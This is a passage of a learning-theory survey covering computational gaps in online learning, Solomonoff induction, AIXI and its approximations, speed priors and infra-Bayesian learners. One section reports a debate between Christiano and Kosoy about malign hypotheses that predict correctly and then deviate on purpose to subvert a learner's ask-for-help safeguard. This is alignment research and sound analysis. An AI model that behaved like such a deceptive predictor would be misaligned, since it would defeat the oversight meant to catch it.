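Under standard assumptions, some classes provably have a gap, which can be very large for online learners. In 1990, Blum constructed a class that is easy to learn from random examples but hard to learn online, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Each rule in the class has a secret n-bit key, which generates an exponentially long chain of strings with random-looking labels. Given any string in the chain and its label, a learner can quickly compute the label of any later string, but no fast method can do the same for earlier strings.

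With random examples, the learner only has to keep the earliest string it has seen. After 1,000 examples, the chance that the next one comes earlier is about 1 in 1,000. An online adversary can instead present the chain in reverse order, so that each new string comes before all the previous ones. A fast learner is then wrong about half the time for exponentially many rounds, while a majority vote over the 2^n keys would make at most n mistakes.

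*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) replaces the cryptographic assumption with a weaker one, that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms. Each rule in its class corresponds to a logical formula φ with n variables. An input consists of a formula and a position i. If the formula is φ, the label is the i-th bit of an encoding of φ's first satisfying assignment, and otherwise it is 0. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so a learner can recover the assignment even if a small fraction of the bits are wrong.

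A learner with unlimited time makes at most one mistake. It predicts 0 until it sees the label 1, which reveals φ, and then finds the satisfying assignment by brute force. The Littlestone dimension of the class is therefore 1. A fast learner can memorise every input that has had the label 1, which limits it to O(n) mistakes.

No fast learner can make only about log n mistakes, unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms. Such a learner would also learn from a number of random examples proportional to log n. To solve φ, someone could pick that many random positions and try all the possible lists of labels for them, since there are only polynomially many. From the correct list, the learner would reconstruct most of the encoding, and decoding it gives a satisfying assignment, which is easy to check. Under the stronger assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time even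 for randomised algorithms, a fast learner must make a number of mistakes proportional to n, by the same argument.

The result covers learners that can use any kind of predictor. Every rule in the class is a small decision tree, which is easy to evaluate, so the difficulty lies in finding the right one. In 2008, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that the usual reductions from NP-complete problems probably cannot prove that a class is hard to learn regardless of how much data is available. Blanc and colleagues avoid this obstacle because their argument applies only to learners that use few examples.

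### When the data source must be efficient

These models let an adversary with unlimited computing power choose the inputs. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Samplability makes learning easier*, study what changes when a computationally efficient source produces the inputs instead. Unlike smoothed online learning, which limits how concentrated the inputs can be, this assumption limits only the computation needed to produce them.

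Their example uses an exponentially large set H of inputs. Rules may label the points of H in any way but must label everything else 0. The VC dimension is the size of H, so a learner that must work for every possible distribution needs exponentially many examples. But they choose H to be evasive, which means that an efficient source can hardly ever produce points of H, except for a limited number that it has in effect stored. If the source is a circuit with s gates, on the order of (s log s)/ε stored points account for all but a fraction ε of its output in H. With 10,000 gates and ε = 0.1, this is about a million points, ignoring constants. The learner can therefore memorise the examples labelled 1 and predict 0 for everything else.

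A random set works as H because there are only about 2^(s log s) circuits of that size, and a random set is very unlikely to contain much of any one widely spread distribution. With high probability, it therefore evades all the widely spread distributions these circuits generate. The rules in this example are too complicated for small circuits to compute. Blanc and colleagues also give a class of rules that small circuits can compute, which takes more than polynomial time to learn in general but only polynomial time when the data come from efficient sources. This requires one-way functions and an evasive set whose members are easy to recognise, and nobody has proved unconditionally that either exists.

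They extend these results to online learning, where both the number of mistakes and the running time can depend on the adversary's computing power. The dependence can be abrupt. For some classes, a polynomial number of random examples is enough if the source has s gates, but an exponential number is needed if it has slightly more than sn log s.

This assumption does not help with noisy parity, because the inputs are coin tosses and anyone who knows the secret subset can generate the labels quickly. It does not help with the perceptron either, because generating each example takes only random Gaussian numbers and one sum. Blum's adversary is also efficient, since it can use the key to compute any string in the chain directly and so present the strings in reverse order.

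## Solomonoff induction and AIXI: mixtures over all programs

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed averaging over every pattern a computer can generate when a learner doesn't know in advance which patterns its data may contain. This mixture has the same kind of regret bound as a mixture over a million hypotheses, but no computer can evaluate it. Researchers have therefore looked for versions a computer can run, and have disagreed about how much of the original guarantee those versions keep.

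### Solomonoff's mixture

Fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other computer when it gets a suitable program. This one reads its program as a string of bits and prints its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing anything. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x when coin tosses supply the program:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\ \text{output of } p \text{ starts with } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

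where |p| is the length of program p in bits, counting only the bits that the machine has read by the time it has printed x. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so strings with short programs get most of the weight. Up to a constant factor, M is also a Bayesian mixture over all the distributions that programs can approximate from below. In that form, a distribution μ has prior weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for it.

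For M, the usual regret bound for a mixture, −ln(prior weight), is K(μ) ln 2. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, M's total log loss is at most 693 nats, even on an infinite sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the same bound for the sum, over the sequence, of one minus the probability M gave each true symbol. A learner that always predicts the bit M considers likelier errs only when M gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2. Each error adds at least ln 2 to the log loss, so there are at most 1,000 errors.

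A similar bound holds for random sources. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* cites Solomonoff's 1978 result that the complexity $K(\mu)$ of the true distribution $\mu$ limits the total expected squared difference between M's forecasts and the true probabilities. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, extends this to any loss between 0 and 1. The square root of the mixture's total expected loss is at most $\sqrt{2K(\mu)\ln 2}$ larger than the square root of the total expected loss of a predictor that knows $\mu$. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe and the informed predictor makes 100,000 expected errors, the mixture makes at most about 125,000.

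These bounds depend on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines can lengthen every program by the length of an interpreter. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the bound on log loss rises by up to about 6,900 nats. This increase is constant, so it hardly matters over billions of observations, but over a few hundred it can make the bound useless.

### Why no computer can evaluate it

No program can compute M's forecasts. If a program of c bits could, a slightly longer program could call it at every step and print the bit to which M gives the lower probability. If the extra code takes 100 bits, M can make at most c + 100 errors on the resulting infinite sequence, but it errs at every step.

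For every computable predictor, the same construction gives a computable sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, although some other program predicts it perfectly. A mixture over hypotheses that a computer can list and run is itself computable, so it must leave out some computable sequences. The same is true of a learner that goes through such a list in order and follows the first hypothesis that fits the data. The list cannot simply contain all programs, because some stop printing, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance.

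Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, measure how far the mixture is from being computable. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a total whenever the output of p reaches x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how much is still missing. A forecast is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimates can move both up and down. They still converge to the right value, which makes the forecast limit computable, but there is no indication of how close the current estimate is.

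| Quantity | What an ordinary computer can do |
|---|---|
| M(x) for a whole string | approximate it from below |
| M's forecast of the next symbol | approach it in the limit, but neither steadily from below nor steadily from above |
| The forecast after removing programs that stop printing | not even approach it in the limit, for some universal machines |

The last row concerns a defect of M, whose forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than one because some programs print x and then nothing more. Rescaling the forecasts to add up to one keeps them limit computable. Removing every program that eventually stops printing seems cleaner but is harder. Confirming that a program prints forever requires solving infinitely many halting problems, because for every k one must determine whether the program ever prints k symbols.

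Leike and Hutter prove that the mixture left after removing unproductive programs is not limit-computable. They start with a universal machine that normally gives equal weight to a string and its mirror image, with 0s and 1s exchanged. They then choose a yes-or-no question about n that no limit computation can answer correctly for every number n. For each n, they add one program that prints a marker string, then continues forever only if the answer is yes. Once unproductive programs are removed, the marker and its mirror image have different weights exactly when the answer is yes. If the mixture were limit-computable, a limit computation could therefore answer the question for every n, contradicting the choice of question.

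### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It is an agent that uses Solomonoff's idea to choose actions. In each cycle, the agent takes an action a and receives a percept x, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The hypotheses are now environments: programs that give the probabilities of percepts for any sequence of actions. Their mixture is

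$$\xi(x_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m}),$$

and with m as its last cycle, AIXI chooses in cycle t the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(x_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m}).$$

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action. It may therefore use a cycle to run a test if the result is likely to lead to better choices later. Even if the agent were given ξ, planning would take a lot of computation. With four actions, 16 percepts and eight cycles, there are 64^8, or about 2.8 × 10^14, possible futures.

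AIXI is less computable than Solomonoff's forecasts. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the original definition with an infinite, discounted future is not limit computable, and they identify two causes. One is that when two actions have exactly equal value, their estimates may keep overtaking each other, so the preferred action may never settle. An agent that accepts a nearly optimal action can avoid this by switching only when another action is clearly ahead.

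The other cause is the definition of value, which counts only futures in which the percepts never end. Deciding which futures those are is hard for the same reason as removing programs that stop printing. Leike and Hutter replace this definition with a recursive one, which also counts rewards received before the percepts end. With both changes, they obtain a limit-computable agent whose expected reward is within any chosen ε of the optimum. Even this agent is as hard to compute as the halting problem, at least for some universal machines, so no one can bound the time it needs to reach a good choice.

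The choice of machine also matters more for AIXI than for prediction. With a poor prior, a predictor makes a fixed number of extra errors, because its forecasts do not affect the data it receives, but an agent may never take the action that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI explores too little to overcome a poor prior and can therefore remain suboptimal forever.

### AIXItl: trying every short program

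The simplest computable version of AIXI limits programs to l bits in length and t steps of running time per cycle. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* first considers a mixture over all environments within these limits. Planning with this mixture takes about 2^l times as long as brute-force planning with one known environment. The resulting agent is slow, and it is also weak because it is only guaranteed to compete with other brute-force planners. In chess, for example, a brute-force planner limited to a reasonable running time plays poorly.

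AIXItl, the version that *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* prefers, searches over policies instead. A policy here is a program that outputs an action together with an estimate of its own future reward under ξ. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Go through all strings of up to a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some policy never overestimates its own value. Discard policies longer than l bits.
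2. In each cycle, run every remaining policy for at most t steps. Count the estimate of any policy that has not finished as zero.
3. Take the action of the policy with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a worthless policy could win every vote by outputting an enormous estimate. AIXItl's estimate is guaranteed to be at least as high as that of any policy within the limits that has a short enough proof. The algorithm does not average over policies, and the mixture only defines the value that the estimates must not exceed.

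AIXItl takes time of order t × 2^l per cycle. For l = 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, 2^l is 1.3 × 10^30. If each policy gets a billion steps, one action takes 1.3 × 10^39 steps, or 40 trillion years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second. AIXItl must also search for proofs. It does this only once, but the time grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, which are usually much longer than the policies. AIXItl is not guaranteed to match a good policy that cannot justify its actions by a provable estimate, because such a policy gets no credit.

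### Speed priors

A different way to make the mixture computable is to reduce the weight of slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare two such priors. If program p takes t(p, x) steps to print x, then, up to a constant factor in the second case,

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{Fast}(x) \approx \sum_{p}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

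where both sums run over the programs that print x. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed S_Fast in 2002, and Filan and colleagues introduced S_Kt. A 100-bit program that needs about a million steps contributes 2^−100 to Solomonoff's M, 2^−120 to S_Kt and 2^−220 to S_Fast. Under S_Kt, all the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

The time penalty adds few errors if the data come from a fast program. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits in n² steps. Printing a million bits takes it 10^12 steps, which gives a time penalty of about 40 bits. Ignoring constants, S_Kt therefore makes at most about 1,040 errors and S_Fast about 2,040, compared with 1,000 for M. Both priors make only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time.

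For random sources, S_Kt predicts well whenever a polynomial-time program can compute the source's probabilities to within a constant factor. Its expected extra loss over n symbols is at most of order √(n log n). It is not known whether S_Fast also predicts well under this condition, and Filan and colleagues suspect that it does not. A typical record of n fair coin tosses has no program much shorter than n bits, and S_Fast counts program length twice. The proof therefore allows an extra log loss of n ln 2, which is too large to guarantee anything.

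S_Fast is easier to compute. Schmidhuber's procedure works in phases, and phase i runs each program p of length $|p| \le i$ for up to $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. The first k phases take about $k\,2^{k+1}$ steps. Later phases add at most $2^{-k}$ to S_Fast in total, so the procedure can stop when k is slightly larger than the logarithm of 1/S_Fast(x). The computation takes time exponential in the length of x.

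The known stopping rule for S_Kt takes far longer than the one for S_Fast. Programs longer than k bits each need more than k steps just to be read, but there can be so many that together they contribute up to 1/(k + 1) to the string's probability. To approximate a probability near 2^−n, the procedure must therefore continue to about phase 2^n, which makes the running time doubly exponential in n. Suppose a 10-bit string has probability 2^−10 under S_Kt and 2^−20 under S_Fast, and an error of 10 percent is acceptable. The procedure then needs about 8 × 10^8 steps for S_Fast and more than 10^6000 for S_Kt.

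These are upper bounds, and nobody knows whether a much better procedure exists. Filan and colleagues prove only that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior to within a fixed small percentage. The argument is the same as for M. If such an algorithm existed, the sequence whose every bit is the opposite of the algorithm's forecast would take polynomial time to compute. The prior would then have to predict that sequence well, which contradicts how the sequence was built. On sequences generated by polynomial-time programs, the approximation takes polynomial time for S_Fast and exponential time for S_Kt.

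Vladimir Vovk had avoided the contradiction in 1989 by fixing a polynomial time limit for the hypotheses in advance. His predictor also runs in polynomial time but exceeds that limit, so a hypothesis that always predicts the opposite of what the predictor does falls outside the class.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: context trees in place of programs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first practical agent that follows the AIXI equation directly. They replaced the mixture over programs with a mixture over context trees, which context tree weighting can compute exactly, and replaced exhaustive planning with random simulation.

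The agent writes every action, observation and reward as bits. It keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, using the most recent bits of the history, including the actions, as context. The trees predict only percept bits, since the agent chooses the actions. Because the prior treats the trees as independent, the mixture over all combinations of trees is a product of one mixture per bit, and the recursion computes each of these exactly. With a context of 96 bits, the number of trees for a single bit has about 10^28 digits. Updating the mixture after one percept changes only one path in each tree, which came to about 2,600 node updates in the largest test, with 24 percept bits.

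To plan, the agent simulates possible futures with a method called ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation does the following:

1. Starting from the current history, choose an action that has done well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a percept at random from the mixture's forecast, and update the context trees as if it had really occurred.
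3. Repeat up to the planning horizon, choosing actions at random once the simulation leaves the part of the search tree already built.
4. Add the simulated rewards to the averages of the actions taken, then undo the updates to the context trees.

With more simulations, the estimated values approach those of the full calculation with maxima and sums. The agent updates the trees inside the simulation, so its imagined future self learns from imagined percepts, as in AIXI.

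### Test domains and scores

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and one very large one, without giving it the rules of any of them. In Tiger, for instance, one door hides a tiger and another hides gold. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's correct side with probability 0.85. In Extended Tiger the reward for the gold is 30, but the agent starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before it can open a door.

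During learning, the agent ran 500 simulations per move. Its contexts were 32 to 96 bits long and its horizons were 2 to 12 moves. The table shows the resources it needed for near-optimal play on a workstation with two quad-core processors. Scores are average rewards per cycle over 5,000 cycles without exploration. The last column is for an agent that replaces ρUCT with a simpler planner, which tries each first action many times and follows it with random moves.

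| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Score | Score with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
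| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Kuhn poker the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or 0.056. The simpler planner failed on Extended Tiger, which requires several coordinated moves, and scored close to the −1 that an agent would get by listening forever. On most of the other problems the two planners did equally well, so an accurate model seems to have mattered more than deep planning. The agent matched or beat two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where Veness and colleagues compared them.

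The ninth problem was a version of Pacman in a 17-by-17 maze, with about 10^60 states, that the agent saw only through 16 bits of local observation. The agent learned to avoid running into walls, look for food and flee from ghosts, and it improved with both more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Each cycle takes 26 bits, so the 96-bit context covered less than four cycles. The agent also planned only four moves ahead.

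### What the narrower class gives up

If the true environment depends only on a bounded stretch of recent history, with fixed probabilities, and the agent's contexts are long enough, the total squared error of its forecasts is guaranteed to grow only logarithmically with time. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's long-run reward approaches the optimum in such environments if no mistake is irreversible, although they say the argument is not completely rigorous.

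Outside this class, the loss can be very large. The binary digits of π have a short program, so Solomonoff's mixture makes a limited number of errors on them, while a context tree of fixed depth will probably never do better than guessing. Some rules with short programs can be represented by a tree, but only a huge one. If a reward equals the parity of the last 20 random bits, the tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 2^20 contexts, and the agent must see about a million different contexts before it can predict the reward reliably. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could not cope with real images or sound.

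The agent also loses AIXI's principled exploration. It plans only a few moves ahead, and the benefit of an experiment usually comes later than that. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act randomly with a probability that started at 0.9 or more and decayed. In the Pacman test, this probability was still 0.37 after 100,000 cycles.

They proposed enlarging the class by letting each level of the tree test any yes-or-no feature of the history, not just one past bit. The recursion still computes the average exactly. If one feature were the parity of the last 20 bits, the rule above would need two leaves instead of a million. But a person or another algorithm has to find the useful features. In 2022 Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng described an agent that selects features written in a logical language and runs a generalised form of context tree weighting on them. They tested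 the agent on controlling simulated epidemics in large contact networks.

### Training networks on random programs

A neural network can also learn to imitate a mixture over programs. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on a universal Turing machine, trained networks to predict the outputs, and reported evidence that the networks learned general prediction strategies. The method works in principle because a predictor's expected log loss on sequences drawn from a mixture is lowest when its forecasts equal the mixture's. It avoids computing a normaliser and shifts the computation from prediction to training.

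The programs have to run within a time limit, so the target is at best a time-bounded version of M. More seriously, training minimises an average loss, while Solomonoff's bound holds for every program separately. Coin tosses produce a particular 100-bit program about once in 10^30 attempts. If the network lost a million nats more than the mixture on that program's output, the average loss would rise by about 10^−24, which no training run could detect. The network may still do well on that sequence by generalising from others, but the proof for the mixture does not guarantee this.

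### Whether the guarantee survives an approximation

The bound for a mixture depends on keeping many hypotheses at once. If all programs are deterministic and a learner follows only the shortest one that fits the data, each error may refute only that program. In the worst case, the learner could go through up to 2^100 programs before reaching the correct 100-bit one, whereas the mixture makes at most 100 errors. The follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm, with a larger penalty for longer programs, would restore a good bound on average loss while following one program per round, but it would need an optimiser over programs, which nobody has.

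Some proposals use disagreement among hypotheses as a warning, so they need more from the mixture than a low average loss. In 2021 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a learner that imitates a human and asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. In a simple case, the human takes one definite action in each situation, and the correct program has prior weight at least δ. The learner acts on its own only if the surviving programs that predict a different action have a total prior weight below δ. It then never takes a wrong action, because the correct program cannot be among those programs. Whenever it asks, the answer eliminates programs with a total weight of at least δ, so it asks at most 1/δ times.

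The most concerning programs predict correctly for a long time and then deviate on purpose. If their total weight is ε, and the learner has already eliminated the ordinary bad predictors, they can force it to ask at most ε/δ questions. The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed about whether such a bound would be useful in practice. Christiano accepted the bound for deterministic humans. For humans who act partly at random, he expected a bound of order (ε/δ)², because harmful programs could deviate through many small shifts in probability. His first objection was that ε/δ might be 2^100 or more.

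The ratio could be that large because the correct program must both describe the laws of the world and locate the learner's data within it. A harmful program could describe another universe whose inhabitants run simulations in order to influence important predictors. They would target situations where a predictor has power, which might specify the data in fewer bits than the correct program needs. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem and suggested changing the prior. The learner would draw a program from Solomonoff's prior and then pass its output through a randomly wired finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. The automaton would locate the data, and since this prior would penalize large automata only slightly, the harmful program would lose its advantage.

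Christiano replied that he had considered something similar but had run into universes so large that they run every possible computation, so the prior could choose among those computations without a penalty. Kosoy answered that this choice would be penalized. A random automaton with m states contains a particular n-state mechanism with probability roughly m^−n. For m = 1,000 and n = 100, this probability is 10^−300, compared with 10^−30 for a 100-bit program.

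They still disagreed about how exact the prior has to be. Christiano thought attackers would find any remaining flaw. Kosoy thought most flaws would affect harmful and correct programs alike, and was more optimistic about solving such problems. She thought it should be possible to prove that, under her modified prior, two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar conclusions. She had also argued that a very large ratio would mean we probably live in a simulation, but later withdrew this argument.

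Christiano's other main objection was about computation. Training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and he expected efficient algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time, which leaves the learner unable to notice disagreement between hypotheses. Running all the relevant hypotheses would multiply the computation per prediction by about ε/δ. Kosoy replied that efficient algorithms can probably consider several plausible hypotheses at once, because the harmful program is itself an efficient algorithm and has to consider both its own universe and the one it is attacking. Christiano doubted that this helps anyone write such an algorithm, since the harmful program may only be reasoning about a short list of cases.

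Kosoy suggested several ideas, including training many networks from different starting points. Another was to train, for each prediction, a second model that makes the opposite prediction, and to compare how easily the two models learn. This is close to random playout, which uses two optimiser calls to find the best rule for each label. With an exact optimiser, Kosoy's version would reveal a strong dissenter without running every hypothesis. But neural network training is not an exact optimiser, and it could miss a dissenter without any sign that it had. Kosoy also hoped for a principle by which a search that finds one hypothesis also finds any hypothesis that the first one considers, but she did not know how to prove it.

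Christiano is right that the existing proof does not cover a learner that runs one hypothesis, though Kosoy's proposals might lead to a new proof that does. They also disagreed about what the best hypothesis within a computing budget would look like. Christiano expected it to reason about which parts of reality matter for its predictions, but not to be a description of the world that anyone should believe. Kosoy proposed letting a hypothesis describe only the parts of the world that the learner has enough computing power to model, leaving the rest unspecified.

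## Infra-Bayesian learners: hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Kosoy's last suggestion to Christiano was a hypothesis that describes only part of the world. This is the central idea of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that she and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The learner assumes that every outcome comes from some distribution in the set, and judges an action by its expected reward under the worst of them.

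The motive for the infra-Bayesian approach is computational. A learner can only run hypotheses that fit within its computing power, and a world that contains the learner is more complex than any of these. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, concludes that a realistic agent cannot assume that its class contains the truth. Without that assumption, a Bayesian mixture keeps its log-loss bound but loses the guarantee that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

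### A rule about half of the data

Suppose that every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no pattern that the learner can compute. An infra-Bayesian learner can represent this rule as one hypothesis, the set of all distributions that give every repetition probability 1. This hypothesis determines each even bit once the learner has seen the bit before it. It gives no forecast for an odd bit, because the set contains distributions that give a 1 any probability from 0 to 1. A Bayesian who wants a separate hypothesis for each possible sequence of odd bits needs 2^(T/2) hypotheses for T bits, or about 10^15 for 100 bits.

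Averaging these 10^15 hypotheses with equal weights is easy, because the average just forecasts 1/2 for each odd bit and then predicts with certainty that the next bit will be the same. But this average treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, and Bayes' rule penalises it if they are not. Suppose that 90 percent of the odd bits are 1s, and that the learner's only other hypothesis is that all bits are independent and each is a 1 with probability 0.9. On each pair of bits, the repeating hypothesis loses 0.693 nats, all of it on the odd bit, while the independent one loses 2 × 0.325 = 0.650 on average. After 1,000 pairs, the posterior typically favours the independent hypothesis by a factor of more than 10^18. The learner then guesses 1 for every even bit and is wrong about one time in ten, although it could have predicted these bits perfectly by repeating the odd ones.

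Adding a hypothesis with biased odd bits would fix this case, but the odd bits could deviate from fair coins in countless other ways. Specialists, experts that sleep in some rounds, solve the problem more generally. If the repetition rule is a specialist that wakes only for even bits, its weight doesn't change on the odd ones. With a prior weight of 1/2, it limits the learner's total log loss on the even bits to 0.69 nats, whatever the odd bits are. In effect, a specialist allows every distribution while asleep and exactly one while awake, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can also allow any set of distributions between these extremes.

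### Worst-case value and regret

A credal set κ is a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the value of a reward r under it is the lowest expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}_\kappa[r] = \min_{\mu\in\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[r].$$

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. People usually pay less for a bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black than for the same bet on an urn that is half red and half black, whichever color they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, because a bet on red and a bet on black that each pay $100 if they win would then be worth $100 together, the same total as for the half-and-half urn. If the probability of red can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has a worst-case value of $30.

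For repeated decisions, Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, let a hypothesis M assign a credal set M(a) to each action a. Nature picks a distribution from that set in every round and may use the whole history to do so. If f(a) is the worst-case expected reward of action a, the regret over T rounds is

$$\max_{\text{nature consistent with } M}\Big(T\max_a f(a) - \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]\Big).$$

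Suppose a learner earns one point for each correct guess of 100 bits that obey the repetition rule. It can guarantee 50 points on the even bits, and an average of 25 on the odd bits by guessing them with coin tosses that nature cannot foresee. A learner that earns 75 points therefore has no regret against this hypothesis, even if every bit was a 1 and it could have earned 100. But if the class also contains the hypothesis that every bit is a 1, then both hypotheses are true in that case, and low regret against both requires a score near 100. In general, a learner with low regret against the whole class earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees.

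This benchmark is weaker than the best fixed action in hindsight, the usual benchmark for adversarial data. Appel and Kosoy defend it by showing that when a decision problem lasts several steps and nature can choose from a set at each step, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Where the computation returns

With few outcomes and a few linear constraints, finding the worst distribution is a small linear program. The difficulty returns when outcomes have many parts. Suppose an outcome is a subset S of n variables, as with the monotone disjunctions, and the hypothesis is that S contains at least one variable from every pair observed so far. The worst-case size of S is the size of the smallest such set, so there is no need to count them all. Finding the smallest is still NP-hard, although a simple method gets within a factor of two.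 The lowest probability that S contains a variable from a new pair is always 0, because S could consist of all the other variables. This forecast needs no computation, but it is much less useful than the mixture's.

Updating a set of distributions is also harder than updating a single one. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player wins $1 if the ball drawn is yellow, and otherwise wins $1 for correctly naming red or black. A player who maximizes the worst-case probability of winning plans to name black, which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, while naming red could win with probability only 1/3. If the player then learns that the ball is not yellow, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately gives black a probability between 0 and 2/3 and red a probability between 1/3 and 1. Red now has the higher worst-case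 probability, so the player abandons the plan.

To update consistently, the learner has to store more than a set of distributions. For each distribution, it also has to keep the probability the distribution gave to what happened and the reward expected under it in the case that did not happen. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives such an update rule, which is equivalent to an earlier one by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

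Finally, the learner must choose the action with the best worst case, which amounts to solving a zero-sum game against nature. If both sides have N unstructured strategies, Hazan and Koren's result implies that solving the game takes time of order √N, even when best responses can be computed quickly.

### Optimism about the worst case

Kosoy's 2024 thesis avoids the updating problem by making each round a separate decision, so the learner only has to find out which hypothesis is true. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. The hypothesis fixes the average number of leisure trips that residents of one district make, but not how they divide them between the beach and the cinema, which nobody can predict. If the lights on both roads have the same timing, the split doesn't affect the total waiting time. Otherwise, in the worst case, everyone takes the road with the longer wait.

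In her general setting, Z numbers describe a hypothesis, and each action's credal set consists of the distributions whose average outcome satisfies W linear equations. Her algorithm, IUCB, repeats three steps:

1. Among the hypotheses not yet ruled out, find the one whose best action has the highest worst-case reward.
2. Repeat that action until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses.
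3. Discard the hypotheses whose equations the average outcome violates by more than chance would explain.

If the rewards fall clearly short of what the optimistic hypothesis guarantees, the average outcome must violate that hypothesis's equations, which gives the learner evidence against it. With finitely many possible outcomes, the regret over T rounds is of order Z²R√(WT)/s, up to logarithmic factors. Here R measures how unevenly the equations respond to the parameters, and s is the sine of the smallest angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the space of distributions. The constants are so large that with three parameters, one equation, four outcomes, R = 2, s = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until nearly 800 million rounds.

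Kosoy also proves that some dependence on R and s is unavoidable. One of her lower bounds shows why she uses equations instead of inequalities. It applies to a family of sets, each described by D numbers, that come arbitrarily close to half-spaces (sets defined by a single inequality). Any algorithm has regret of at least order $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$ on this family. For D = 21 that is $T^{0.9}$, so a rule as simple as "this average is at least c" can take a very long time to learn.

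Step 1 maximises, over hypotheses and actions, a quantity that is itself a minimum. Deciding when to stop in step 2 requires finding the remaining hypothesis farthest from the data. Both problems are hard in general, although the algorithm runs step 1 only about Z² times, up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy writes that her analysis ignored computational complexity and lists an efficient implementation as an open problem.

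### A market of hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy split the task into forecasting outcomes and choosing actions. Their forecaster, the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE), works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis M has a bettor with some wealth, and the market's forecast for the chosen action is a distribution p. If μ is the member of M(a) closest to p, the bettor's wealth after outcome o is multiplied by

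$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(o)}{p(o)}} + D^2, \qquad D^2 = 1-\sum_{o'}\sqrt{\mu(o')\,p(o')},$$

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions. Under p, the square root averages 1 − D², so every bet is fair at the market's odds. If the true distribution lies in M(a), the bettor's wealth grows on average by a factor of at least 1 + 2D².

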